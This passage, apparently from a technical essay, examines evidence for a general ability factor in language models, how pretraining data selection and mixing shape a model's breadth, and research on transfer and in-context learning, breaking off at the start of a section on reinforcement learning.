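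Krakauer also argues for specialisation from the correlations that remain after he subtracts the first component from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks all correlate equally, removing the first component leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is almost the same as Krakauer's average, whether or not there are any trade-offs.

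Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate (0.59), as do school arithmetic and coding (0.53). This is only weak evidence of two smaller groups beneath the general factor, because the shuffling test doesn't support a second factor.

### Model size

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Social scientists who look for hidden abilities in test scores usually ignore size because people have no equivalent. Computer scientists use scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data or training compute. Kearns compares the two approaches and a combination of them on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks, including counting objects, following shuffled items and detecting sarcasm.

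An ordinary factor model of these scores produces one dominant factor, which accounts for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors jointly explain. Model size accounts for 47 per cent of the differences between AI models on this factor. Kearns then allows an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, and lets size influence the abilities directly. With these changes, the dominant factor is replaced by two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent, and a smaller one with 14. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

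The results don't support this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors account for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore splits even when the statistical model leaves out size. The split doesn't rule out a general ability either, because all three factors rise with size and so probably correlate with one another. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a general factor above its broad abilities because those abilities correlate.

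A simpler calculation in the same thesis better shows how much size matters. Kearns predicts each model's score on each task from its size, then correlates the prediction errors between tasks. The average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance falls from about 62 per cent to about 49. Size therefore explains a substantial part of the general factor, but not most of it. Some of the rest may come from the amount and quality of training data, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

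Kearns also tests how well estimates of models' abilities predict their scores. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimates the abilities from the other 18, uses the 80 per cent of models that did worst on the held-out task to learn how abilities relate to scores on it, and then predicts the scores of the remaining models. The rival scaling-law method, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, compresses benchmark scores into a few principal components and uses these as abilities.

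| Method | Average squared error on the best models |
|---|---|
| Factors combined with size | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The errors are on a transformed scale, so only their relative sizes matter. The combined model has the lowest average error, but its advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of that advantage comes from one task, which lists what a person did during a day and asks when they could have done something else. Both methods improve on size alone by a much larger margin. Scores on other tasks contain information about a new task that size doesn't provide, which would be surprising if the common factor were only a substitute for size. But all 19 tasks are multiple-choice questions from one collection, so this is a fairly easy test of generality.

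### A statistical factor is not yet an ability

A general factor summarises correlations, and many different causes can produce the same correlations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point against Spearman in 1916. Thomson proposed instead that the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements and each test draws on many of them. Tests would then correlate because they share elements, even though no single ability affects them all.

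Suppose a model can have any of 1,000 unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 800 of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 640 skills, so if every skill matters equally, their scores will correlate at about 640/800, or 0.8. Across five such benchmarks, the first principal component will account for about 84 per cent of the variance, the same share as if a single ability had produced the correlations. For a language model, the skills could include knowledge of particular facts, habits of style and small procedures such as carrying a digit.

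Other theories of human intelligence also assume no single cause. Mutualism, for example, holds that abilities start out separate and help each other develop, as reading and history do. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical factor, which he considers well established in AI scores, from a general ability that causes those scores.

According to Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, benchmark designers usually try to represent a skill by collecting as many examples of it as they can, while psychologists more often try to show that a particular ability causes the answers by ruling out other explanations. If a benchmark only represents its tasks, a high score fairly summarizes performance on those tasks but gives no reason to expect success on others.

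Epoch AI describes the two possibilities for language models as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the contingent world, each ability requires separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them and developers have the money to do it. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Testing models on a new kind of task would distinguish them. In the deep world, a model with high scores elsewhere should do well on the new task, but in the contingent world it should do well only if its developers had prepared it for something similar.

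"Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and tool use, and its models didn't become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, but weaker evidence than it seems, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on others.

Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and was not in the training data, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues have a loosely similar result from picture puzzles adapted from a human intelligence test. Ten models' scores on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could be nearly 0.7. It is also hard to know what is unusual for a model when its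 developers don't disclose its training data.

Changing the training would be a more direct test than adding benchmarks. A researcher could train two otherwise identical models, give only one of them extra mathematics, and compare their results in law. The extra mathematics should help with law in the deep world but make little difference in the contingent world.

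## How the choice of pretraining data sets a model's breadth

Whenever developers choose training data, they train small models that differ only in their data and compare them on many tasks. They do this to build better models rather than to test for a general ability, but the results also show which data affect which abilities.

A curator, the person or team who chooses the data, decides which sources to collect, which duplicates and poor pages to remove, and what share of the training data comes from each source. The curator also decides how often to repeat scarce text and which data to save for the end of training.

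### Sources and duplicates

Poolside, a company that builds models for programming, describes its pretraining data in detail in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The pool holds about 27 trillion unique tokens in more than 50 groups, including web pages, code, academic papers, books and text generated by other models. Some choices about which data to include limit a model's range immediately. For example, Poolside keeps only the English pages from its web crawl, so the model can learn other languages only from the rest of the pool.

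Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, used classifiers to score 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, on 12 features of storytelling. Posts from Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg often follow a character's point of view and dwell on conflict, but seldom place the reader at a definite time. Wikipedia shows the opposite pattern. A curator who replaces Reddit with Wikipedia therefore also changes the storytelling in the training data, perhaps without noticing.

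The name of a source is still a crude guide to these features, which on average vary 96 per cent as much within one source as in the whole collection. Johnson, Ash and colleagues didn't train language models on different mixtures of data, so their results don't show that a model trained on fewer stories would write worse ones.

Web crawlers return to the same sites, so a page can appear in many snapshots of the web. Poolside removes near-copies within each snapshot but keeps copies that appear in different snapshots, because this gave better scores on knowledge tests. Its explanation is that pages that recur across snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts. Removing duplicates therefore partly determines how much weight each page gets in training, since a page kept from ten snapshots counts ten times. This presumably favours common knowledge over rare knowledge found on obscure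 pages that may count only once, though Poolside gives no figures to confirm this.

### Filters for quality

Much of the web is advertising, menus and garbled fragments. To remove them, curators often have a large language model grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then train a smaller, faster classifier to predict these grades, run it on the whole crawl, and discard every page that scores below a threshold.

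*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that such a classifier responds to style as well as substance. Rephrasing a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to pass the filter. The filter could then remove a clear explanation in a chatty forum post and keep a dull encyclopaedia entry. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) also cites an earlier finding that classifier filters may remove good text in dialect, colloquial language and the speech of particular social groups.

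*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) confirms that these filters raise benchmark scores. They mainly favour text that is unlike most of the bad examples, and the gains don't come from the text's resemblance to the high-quality examples that the classifier learned from. In some experiments, filtered web text produced better models than the high-quality examples themselves, although there were enough of those to train on. This suggests that a curator could get much of the benefit by removing obvious rubbish and keeping the rest.

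In the same paper, however, training on high-scoring text didn't help models learn low-scoring text any faster. If a filter discards most informal writing, adding more formal writing may not make up for the lost breadth.

Poolside rates noise and information separately, since a cluttered page can still be useful. Its filter deletes only the 25.8 per cent of web samples that it scores as clear noise, then ranks the rest and samples more heavily from the top. This readmitted about 34 per cent of the high-quality documents that its older rules and classifiers had excluded. Poolside presumably used its own scoring to decide which documents were "high-quality", so the figure partly measures disagreement between two filters. It still shows how much a change of filter can alter a model's training data.

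### The mixing problem

The curator then has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, developed a method for the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models. They divide the data into m groups and describe a mixture as a vector of shares, p = (p₁, …, pₘ), that add up to 1. If training uses R tokens in total, pⱼ · R of them come from group j. The aim is to find the shares that minimize

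(1/n) · Σ fᵢ(p), summed over n tasks

where fᵢ(p) is the loss on task i of a model trained on mixture p. The loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, so lower is better.

Training a large model on every candidate mixture would be far too expensive, so developers use small "proxy" models:

1. Train many proxies on different mixtures and test each on every task.
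2. Fit a regression, an equation that predicts the loss on each task from the shares.
3. Search for the shares with the lowest predicted average loss, then train the large model on them.

Chen, Murray and colleagues got the best results from the equation

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

Here cᵢ is a loss that no mixture can remove, and Aᵢ contains one number for each group of data. The more negative the number, the more that group helps with the task.

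In an invented example, a model is trained on a mixture of code and conversation, and its loss on a coding task is 0.4 + e^(−2x), where x is the share of code. Raising that share from 0 to 25 per cent lowers the loss from 1.40 to 1.01, but raising it from 25 to 50 per cent lowers the loss only to 0.77. If the loss on a conversation task is 0.4 + e^(−2(1−x)), the average of the two losses is lowest when the mixture is half code and half conversation.

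Adding a second coding task, identical to the first, to the list of tests raises the best share of code to 67 per cent. The loss on coding then falls to 0.66, but the loss on conversation rises from 0.77 to 0.92, even though the available data and the model are the same as before.

Proxies can be very small. In tests by Chen, Murray and colleagues, proxies with 30 million weights ranked mixtures much as models with a billion weights did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With one million weights, the correlation fell to 0.73. The number of proxies has to grow in proportion to the number of groups, and 24 groups require about 75 proxies.

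The baseline was the "natural" mixture, in which each group's share matches its share of the available text. After five rounds of changes to the data, which ended with 64 groups, a version of the method that uses less compute improved average performance over this baseline by 11.6 per cent. The best mixture reached the natural mixture's final result in about a third as many training steps.

The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best in practice, because the equations are imperfect. Penalising mixtures far from the natural one gave better results. This penalty also protects breadth to some extent, since it discourages mixtures concentrated in a few groups.

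### Gains and losses from AutoMixer

Poolside calls its version of this method AutoMixer. It trained about 60 proxies with half a billion weights each, fitted separate equations for coding, mathematical reasoning, science and engineering knowledge, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge, then maximized a weighted sum of the predicted scores. To check the resulting mixture, Poolside trained a model with 3 billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens and compared it with one trained on a hand-designed mixture.

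| Ability | Benchmarks | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, inside the search | HumanEval+, MBPP+, Crux-I, Crux-O, MultiPL-E | +15% to +54% |
| Coding, outside the search | LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench | +39%, +16% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | +41%, +25% |
| General knowledge | MMLU | +5% |
| Commonsense and school science | ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, PIQA, HellaSwag | −6.8% to −0.9% |

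(ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions and has nothing to do with Chollet's puzzles.)

These are relative changes, so a gain of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 10 points to 15. The gains on LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench show that the new mixture's benefits extend beyond the tests used in the search. But both are also coding tests, so they are weak evidence about breadth.

Commonsense scores fell even though Poolside had an equation for them, presumably because commonsense had little weight in the sum. Poolside attributes the decline to its choice of objectives. If a single ability governed performance on all tasks, better coding and mathematics should have come with better commonsense. The comparison isn't a clean test of that idea, because a larger share for some kinds of text means a smaller share for others, and Poolside had found that conversational and knowledge-focused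 text improves commonsense.

The final mixture for the smaller Laguna model includes 30.6 per cent raw code, 25.4 per cent synthetic and code-related text, 25.2 per cent web pages, 9.0 per cent mathematics and 6.6 per cent knowledge. Books make up 0.7 per cent, which is still over 200 billion of the more than 30 trillion training tokens. This is a sensible mixture for a company that sells coding models.

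### Scarce text and misleading experiments

A search for the best data mixture may select one that needs more of one kind of text than exists. Suppose code makes up 5 per cent of the available text and training uses as many tokens as the whole collection contains. A mixture with 40 per cent code would then go through all of the code eight times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that repeated text was as useful as new text for up to about four repetitions, and that the benefit declined after that.

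If group j contains Nⱼ tokens and makes up a fraction pⱼ of the training mixture, a run of R tokens repeats it pⱼ · R / Nⱼ times. Chen, Murray and colleagues cap this number, usually at four. When they raised the cap, the share of text about software development rose and the share of literature fell. Their 52 tasks covered mathematics, code and commonsense questions, so literature was mostly included because text more useful for those tasks had reached the cap, which made the mixture broader than the tests alone would have.

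Repetition can also make small experiments misleading. Zhou and colleagues combined WikiText, about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with a much larger web crawl. They wanted to find the best mixture for training a model with 1.17 billion weights on 3.74 billion tokens.

The best data mixture in a short run can be a poor choice for a longer one. In a run one-sixteenth as long as the full run, the best mixture was 100 per cent WikiText. This is unsurprising, since the short run went through the articles only twice. The same mixture would have gone through them 32 times in the full run, where the best share was 15 per cent, or about five passes.

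The remedy is to shrink the scarce data in proportion to the run. A run with one-sixteenth of the WikiText articles and one-sixteenth of the training tokens repeats each article as often as the full run does with the same mixture. With this change, the best mixture in the short experiment was 5 per cent WikiText, only ten percentage points from the best share in the full run.

This remedy failed for a model with 30 million weights. The best share in its full run was 75 per cent, but the adjusted short run gave 20 per cent. For the larger model, the best share was 15 per cent. Tiny proxies are therefore risky, because the right amount of repetition depends heavily on a model's size. A cap like the one in *Olmix* should reduce the risk by excluding mixtures with heavy repetition.

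Zhou and colleagues used models that are small by current standards and mostly ran each experiment once. They also judged mixtures only by how well the model predicted unseen high-quality text. Yet even when WikiText was the only test, the best mixture for the 1.17-billion-weight model was 85 per cent web crawl. Varied text can therefore help even with a narrow goal when good text is scarce.

Another response to scarcity is to generate more text. After repeating its best data too often in training one model, Poolside used language models to rephrase documents for the next. Synthetic text made up about 13 per cent of that model's training mixture. Simple rephrasing rewords existing content, so it probably widens the range of styles a model learns more than the range of facts.

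The same trade-off arises with languages that have little text online. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe a common rule called temperature sampling, which raises each language's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose one language makes up 99 per cent of the text and another makes up 1 per cent. At T = 1.43, the value used for the multilingual model mBERT, the smaller language's share rises to about 4 per cent. At T = 3.33, the value used for another model, XLM-R, it rises to about 20 per cent. The model then trains on the smaller language far more, but in a long training run it also repeats the same few documents many times.

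### What to save for last

Developers often save selected text for the end of training because they believe late examples have more influence on the finished model. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring documents by their suitability for teaching schoolchildren, then keeping the top 50 per cent in one late phase and the top 35 per cent in the next. Any bias in the scores therefore has a greater effect on the selected text as training goes on. To avoid losing important subjects, the developers also sampled from clusters of text on chosen topics, such as science and technical documentation, but this doesn't protect topics they didn't choose.

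A late stage can also widen the mixture. According to Chen, Miao and colleagues, mmBERT's developers raised T from 1.43 to 2.00 and then to 3.33 during training of this multilingual model. In the two-language example, the smaller language's share would grow from about 4 per cent to 9 and then 20.

After pretraining, Poolside trained its models on about 60 billion tokens of more specialised material, roughly 40 per cent logic and reasoning, 30 per cent coding and tool use, and 30 per cent general chat. With early versions of this mixture, the model sometimes skipped its reasoning or produced broken reasoning when it had no tools, probably because examples with reasoning usually had tools as well. Choosing the right share of each subject was not enough to prevent this, so Poolside also balanced the presence of reasoning and tools across subjects, which solved the problem.

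In the next stage, about 85 per cent of the tokens showed a model working through coding tasks with tools. Poolside included other material to stop the model from forgetting what it had already learned.

### How the tests decide the breadth

Every search for a good mixture needs a score to improve, and the usual choice is an average. Suppose mixtures X and Y produce these scores on three groups of tasks:

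| Mixture | Coding | Mathematics | Conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The search selects X, although Y's scores are much more even. The geometric mean, which penalises weak scores more, would select Y (0.590 against 0.581). If the curator never tested conversation, X would win by 0.70 to 0.60, and nobody would see its weakness in conversation.

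How a curator counts tasks also affects the mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues divide MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, into parts and count each part as a separate task. They do the same with the programming languages in their coding tests. A benchmark with many parts therefore influences the mixture more than a benchmark with one, even if the parts require much the same ability. Chen, Miao and colleagues list the poor transfer of mixtures between validation sets and objectives among the main unsolved problems in the field. One would expect this if each mixture suits the tests used to select it.

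In *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (November 2026), Zhang, Jing and colleagues found gains from both variety and targeting. They compressed Qwen3-4B from 4 billion weights to 2.27 billion by making neighbouring layers share weights, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. They measured its recovery, which is its score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over eight benchmarks.

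| Training data | Tokens | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| General, mathematical and academic text | 20 billion | 75.6% |
| The same kinds plus diverse web text | 22 billion | 78.6% |
| Targeted mixture, with multiple-choice questions from many subjects and synthetic exercises | 22 billion | 83.6% |

Adding diverse text raised the score on every benchmark. The 10 per cent increase in tokens probably explains little of the improvement, because in the targeted run most scores had almost stopped improving after about 15 billion tokens.

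The targeted mixture added another five points on average, but its effects were uneven. Scores rose by 6.0 percentage points on MATH and 4.9 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the average for seven mostly commonsense tests fell by 1.2. A quarter of the targeted data was multiple-choice questions, but familiarity with that format is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because MATH requires written solutions and ordinary MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, rose by only 0.7 points.

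Zhang and colleagues were restoring abilities that the original model already had. They suggest that each kind of data repairs the paths in the model that it uses. Building these abilities from scratch may require a different mixture, so the result is only indirect evidence about pretraining. The average also depends on the choice of tests, since three of the eight benchmarks are versions of MMLU.

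A curator can add a test for a neglected ability, but no set of tests will cover everything people later ask of a model. Untested abilities have to come from text the curator included for other reasons, or from training on one kind of task that happens to help with another.

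## How training yields abilities beyond the training data

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. They have studied it with mathematical proofs, in toy models that train in hours, and in full language models. The toy models give the clearest results but least resemble the systems people use.

### A guarantee from many related tasks

A learning program chooses a rule from a set of candidates. The set may not contain a good rule if it is too small, but if it is too large, the program needs many examples to tell a good rule from one that fits by chance. People usually choose the set, but *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analyses a program that chooses the set itself, by finding one that works for many related tasks. In handwriting recognition, for example, a step that straightens and centres the image helps with every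 letter. In an experiment Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

For neural networks that learn features shared by all the tasks, Baxter proves that the number of examples needed for each task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible features. Ignoring constant factors, suppose a is 100 and b is 10,000. One task on its own then needs 10,100 examples, but 100 tasks need only 200 each and 1,000 tasks need 110 each. With enough training tasks, the features will probably suit new tasks too.

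This guarantee assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a program that has learned Japanese characters has no guarantee for faces. It also covers only the average error across tasks. If the learned features allow an average error of 5 per cent on new tasks, as many as a quarter of those tasks could still have errors of 20 per cent or more.

The bound is too loose to predict how many tasks a real model needs. Even in the simplest case, Baxter's general theorem requires about 520,000 training tasks to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average error on new tasks is at most five percentage points above the error on the training tasks.

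*On the Measure of a Model* claims that training on n tasks tightens the guarantee by a factor of about √n, or tenfold for 100 tasks, and argues from this for evaluating models on many tasks. The same assumption limits this argument, so results on a hundred coding tests can be a good guide to results on the next coding test but guarantee nothing about conversation.

### When small models start to solve new tasks

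Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran experiments to find how many tasks are necessary. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on linear regression. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers. Each question gives eight inputs, and the answer is the sum of those inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus random noise. The model reads up to 16 questions and predicts each answer from the questions and answers before it. Its weights don't change while it does this, so it has to work out the task from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

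One ideal strategy is to remember the training tasks and work out which of them the examples resemble. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers afresh. Suppose a task has a single hidden number, and the training tasks used only 1 and 4. If the hidden number in a new task is 2, the first strategy will settle on 1, the nearer of the two, however many examples it gets, while regression will approach 2 as the examples increase.

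Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks up to about a million while keeping the total amount of practice fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like the recall strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more, it moved gradually towards regression. The effect of extra practice on the same tasks depended on a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, extra practice moved the model back towards recall, and above it, closer to regression. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

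This is surprising because training is supposed to minimise error on the training tasks, and recall has a lower error on them. Above the threshold, the model solves new tasks partly because it doesn't fit the training tasks as closely as it could.

The threshold also grew slowly as the tasks became more complex. It roughly doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then to 32. Covering all the possible lists would require exponentially more tasks, so the model can't have succeeded merely because every new task resembled an old one.

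These tasks use new hidden numbers but pose the same kind of problem as the training tasks, though Raventós and colleagues call them "fundamentally new". The new lists come from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training lists, as Baxter's theory requires. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a whole family of tasks from a limited sample of it, but not that learning regression helps with anything else.

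### Why a general method appears, and whether it lasts

A simpler experiment shows why a model might learn the general method first. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, generate documents by choosing one of D topics and then picking words at random according to that topic's word frequencies. A model that has memorised the topics can recognise one after a few words and use its frequencies. A model that hasn't can count the words so far and predict each word with probability

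(count + 1) / (t + K)

where t is the number of words so far and K is the size of the vocabulary. If there are four words in the vocabulary and "rain" accounts for five of the first eight words in a document, the prediction for "rain" is 6/12, or one half. This works for any topic, including new ones.

The counting rule belongs to a family of rules described by K² numbers, where K is the number of words, however many topics there are. Memorising D topics takes about D × K numbers. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is about 1,000 numbers for counting and 16,000 for memorising, so the model learns to count first. It specialises only when the number of training words is well above D × K, so adding topics delays specialisation but not the general counting method. With 512 topics, the predicted excess loss of the specialised method is about 0.05 after 160,000 training words and 0.005 after 1.6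 million.

Cagnetta and Christensen derived these predictions without fitting any numbers to the experiments, and the performance of small transformers matched them closely. With a vocabulary of 64 words and only 32 topics, the trained model did worse on new topics than it would have by treating all words as equally likely.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same change as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. In their theory, the log-odds that a model uses recall rather than the general method are

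γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower recall's error is on the training tasks. C is a penalty for the extra complexity of recall, and γ and α are fitted constants. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the first term, but the first term grows as training continues. Suppose that term is 0.1 × √N. If the penalty is 50, recall takes over after 250,000 steps. If more tasks double the penalty to 100, recall takes over after a million steps, four times as many.

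The theory predicted the outputs of transformers very accurately on regression, classification and guessing the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, with only three fitted constants in each setting. Its weakest part is the penalty for complexity. Nobody can compute the true complexity of a strategy, so Wurgaft and colleagues compress code and data for each one and use the file size as an estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate may not match how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement.

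Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined how the network carries out each method. Their tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. The general method uses an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed. The recall method averages information from the whole sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this list with one from another chain's sequence, the model predicted as if its input came from that chain.

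The two circuits compete. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while the memorising circuit takes longer as chains are added. With fewer than about 94 chains, the memorising circuit forms first and the general circuit never develops. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly each circuit forms. Slowing the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. These interventions are stronger evidence than a fitted curve because they changed a suspected cause and moved the threshold in the predicted direction.

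Researchers disagree about whether the general method lasts.

| Study | Tasks | What happens to the general method with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression | Above the threshold, it gets stronger |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns, regression, classification | It gives way to recall, but more slowly with more tasks |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | From about 94 to 7,000 chains it gives way to recall, and above that it probably lasts |
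| Cagnetta and Christensen | Word topics | It eventually gives way if the model is large enough |

Part of the disagreement is about model size. Cagnetta and Christensen consider a model that can store every topic, whereas Gibson and colleagues attribute their upper threshold to the network's limited ability to store and retrieve chains. Gibson's group estimated the figure of 7,000 by extrapolation because a model would take too long to memorise that many chains. Training length also matters. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models slowly drifted towards recall in the urn task even with many tasks, while Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift in regression when they trained their small model four times as long.

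Larger models may therefore need more variety to stay general. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks memorised more, and in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the small transformer raised its threshold. More data on the same tasks doesn't replace variety. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar result. With 10 tasks, test error rose as training continued, but with 100 it fell steadily.

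None of these thresholds can be applied directly to a language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them. For example, a page about tax might be counted as one task or as twenty.

### Combining skills that never appeared together

Tasks in ordinary language also differ in the skills they combine. A model's training data may contain many examples of irony, legal reasoning and cookery but no passage that combines all three. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal argue that models learn to handle such combinations as they get larger.

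Arora and Goyal treat each piece of text as needing a random handful of skills. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of pieces that need two skills each. Two such pieces together need four skills, and the model gets both right about 81 per cent of the time. A better model that fails on only 5 per cent of single pieces gets both right about 90 per cent of the time, so it is as good with four skills as the first model was with two. According to the scaling laws that Arora and Goyal use, making a model about ten times larger, with more data to match, roughly halves its avoidable errors. Each such step would then double the number of skills the model can combine at a given level of success.

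A list of 1,000 skills contains about 41 billion different sets of four, so Arora and Goyal conclude that a model can't have learned every set from examples. Sets of four may be too few for this argument to hold for today's largest training runs. Poolside trained a model on more than 30 trillion tokens, which would be about 700 tokens per set if they were spread evenly, and a single passage that uses ten skills contains 210 sets of four. Real text covers the sets very unevenly, so many rare ones will still be missing, but the argument is safer for sets of five, of which there are over 8 trillion.

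A more serious objection is to the assumption of random mixing. Using four skills together in one passage can be harder than getting two separate passages right, because the skills can interfere with each other. For example, a person who can write a sonnet and explain a mortgage may still struggle to write a sonnet that explains a mortgage.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models combine skills. The test picks a few skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or a particular kind of logical argument, and one of about 100 topics. The model has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from the list, and each can go with any topic, so a model is unlikely to have seen most of the combinations. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that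 it was doing more than repeating combinations from its training data.

I think this is good evidence that a model can put familiar parts together in new ways, but weaker evidence of a general ability to combine skills. The prompt specifies which skills to use, while in ordinary work much of the difficulty is noticing which ones a problem needs. A model can also satisfy some requests by using each skill in a separate clause. And language models did most of the marking, so they might have given the point to text that merely looks like an example of a skill.

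### Code, procedures and brackets

Training on code can improve reasoning in ordinary language. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues reported in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) that their best recipe with code raised scores on natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2 per cent in relative terms, compared with pretraining on text alone. Poolside's results, in which a mixture that greatly improved coding lowered commonsense scores, don't necessarily conflict with this, because the comparisons are different. Adding some code to a mixture that has none may teach the model useful habits, such as keeping track of a variable, while adding more to a mixture that already has plenty mostly displaces other text.

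One possible reason for the benefit is that documents teach procedures as well as facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they seldom did, but they tended to show how to solve that type of problem, sometimes in code. A document that influenced one such question also tended to influence others that needed the same procedure. A model that had only memorised answers would not show this pattern. However, the method only estimates influence, since it doesn't retrain the model without the documents. Applying a shared procedure, such as finding the slope of a line, to a new question is also a fairly short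 step beyond the examples.

Even training on text with no meaning can produce transfer. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) first trained models on strings of interleaved brackets, such as "( [ ( ] ) )", and then pretrained them normally. The bracket stage lasted 500 steps, compared with 10,000 steps and 21 billion tokens in the standard pretraining run. They tested 12 settings, combining three model sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion weights, with four mixtures of pretraining data.

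In nine of the 12 settings, training on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points, and by 1.6 points on average. In the other three, the change was +0.3, 0.0 and −0.5. The gains didn't shrink with model size, and they covered reading, science questions, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. To check that the benefit didn't come from the extra training steps, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave other models 500 steps on ordinary text instead. On average, these models scored within half a point of models with no extra stage, and the bracket models beat them in 10 of the 12 settings.

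Earlier researchers thought that brackets taught models a form of grammar, because both have parts nested inside other parts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link between benchmark gains and the ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Only the artificial tasks that improved long-range retrieval, the ability to find and reuse something from much earlier in the text, also improved benchmark scores. This makes sense because closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it, and answering a question about a story requires finding the relevant sentence. Gibson and colleagues similarly suggest that artificial data can speed up language learning because weak patterns in the data may help circuits such as induction heads form.

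Most settings had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the link with retrieval is a correlation across a few artificial tasks. But the control on ordinary text makes this one of the cleaner demonstrations of transfer in language models. It points to retrieval, a component narrower than general intelligence but useful in many tasks. The transfer also depends on the pretraining data that follows. The gain persisted after a thirteenfold increase in mathematical data but collapsed when the researchers removed web text.

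### Transfer from reinforcement learning

Post-training is a separate case because the model already has a wide range of abilities from pretraining. When training on mathematics improves its answers to legal questions, the model may have learned a new method of reasoning or become better at using one it already had.

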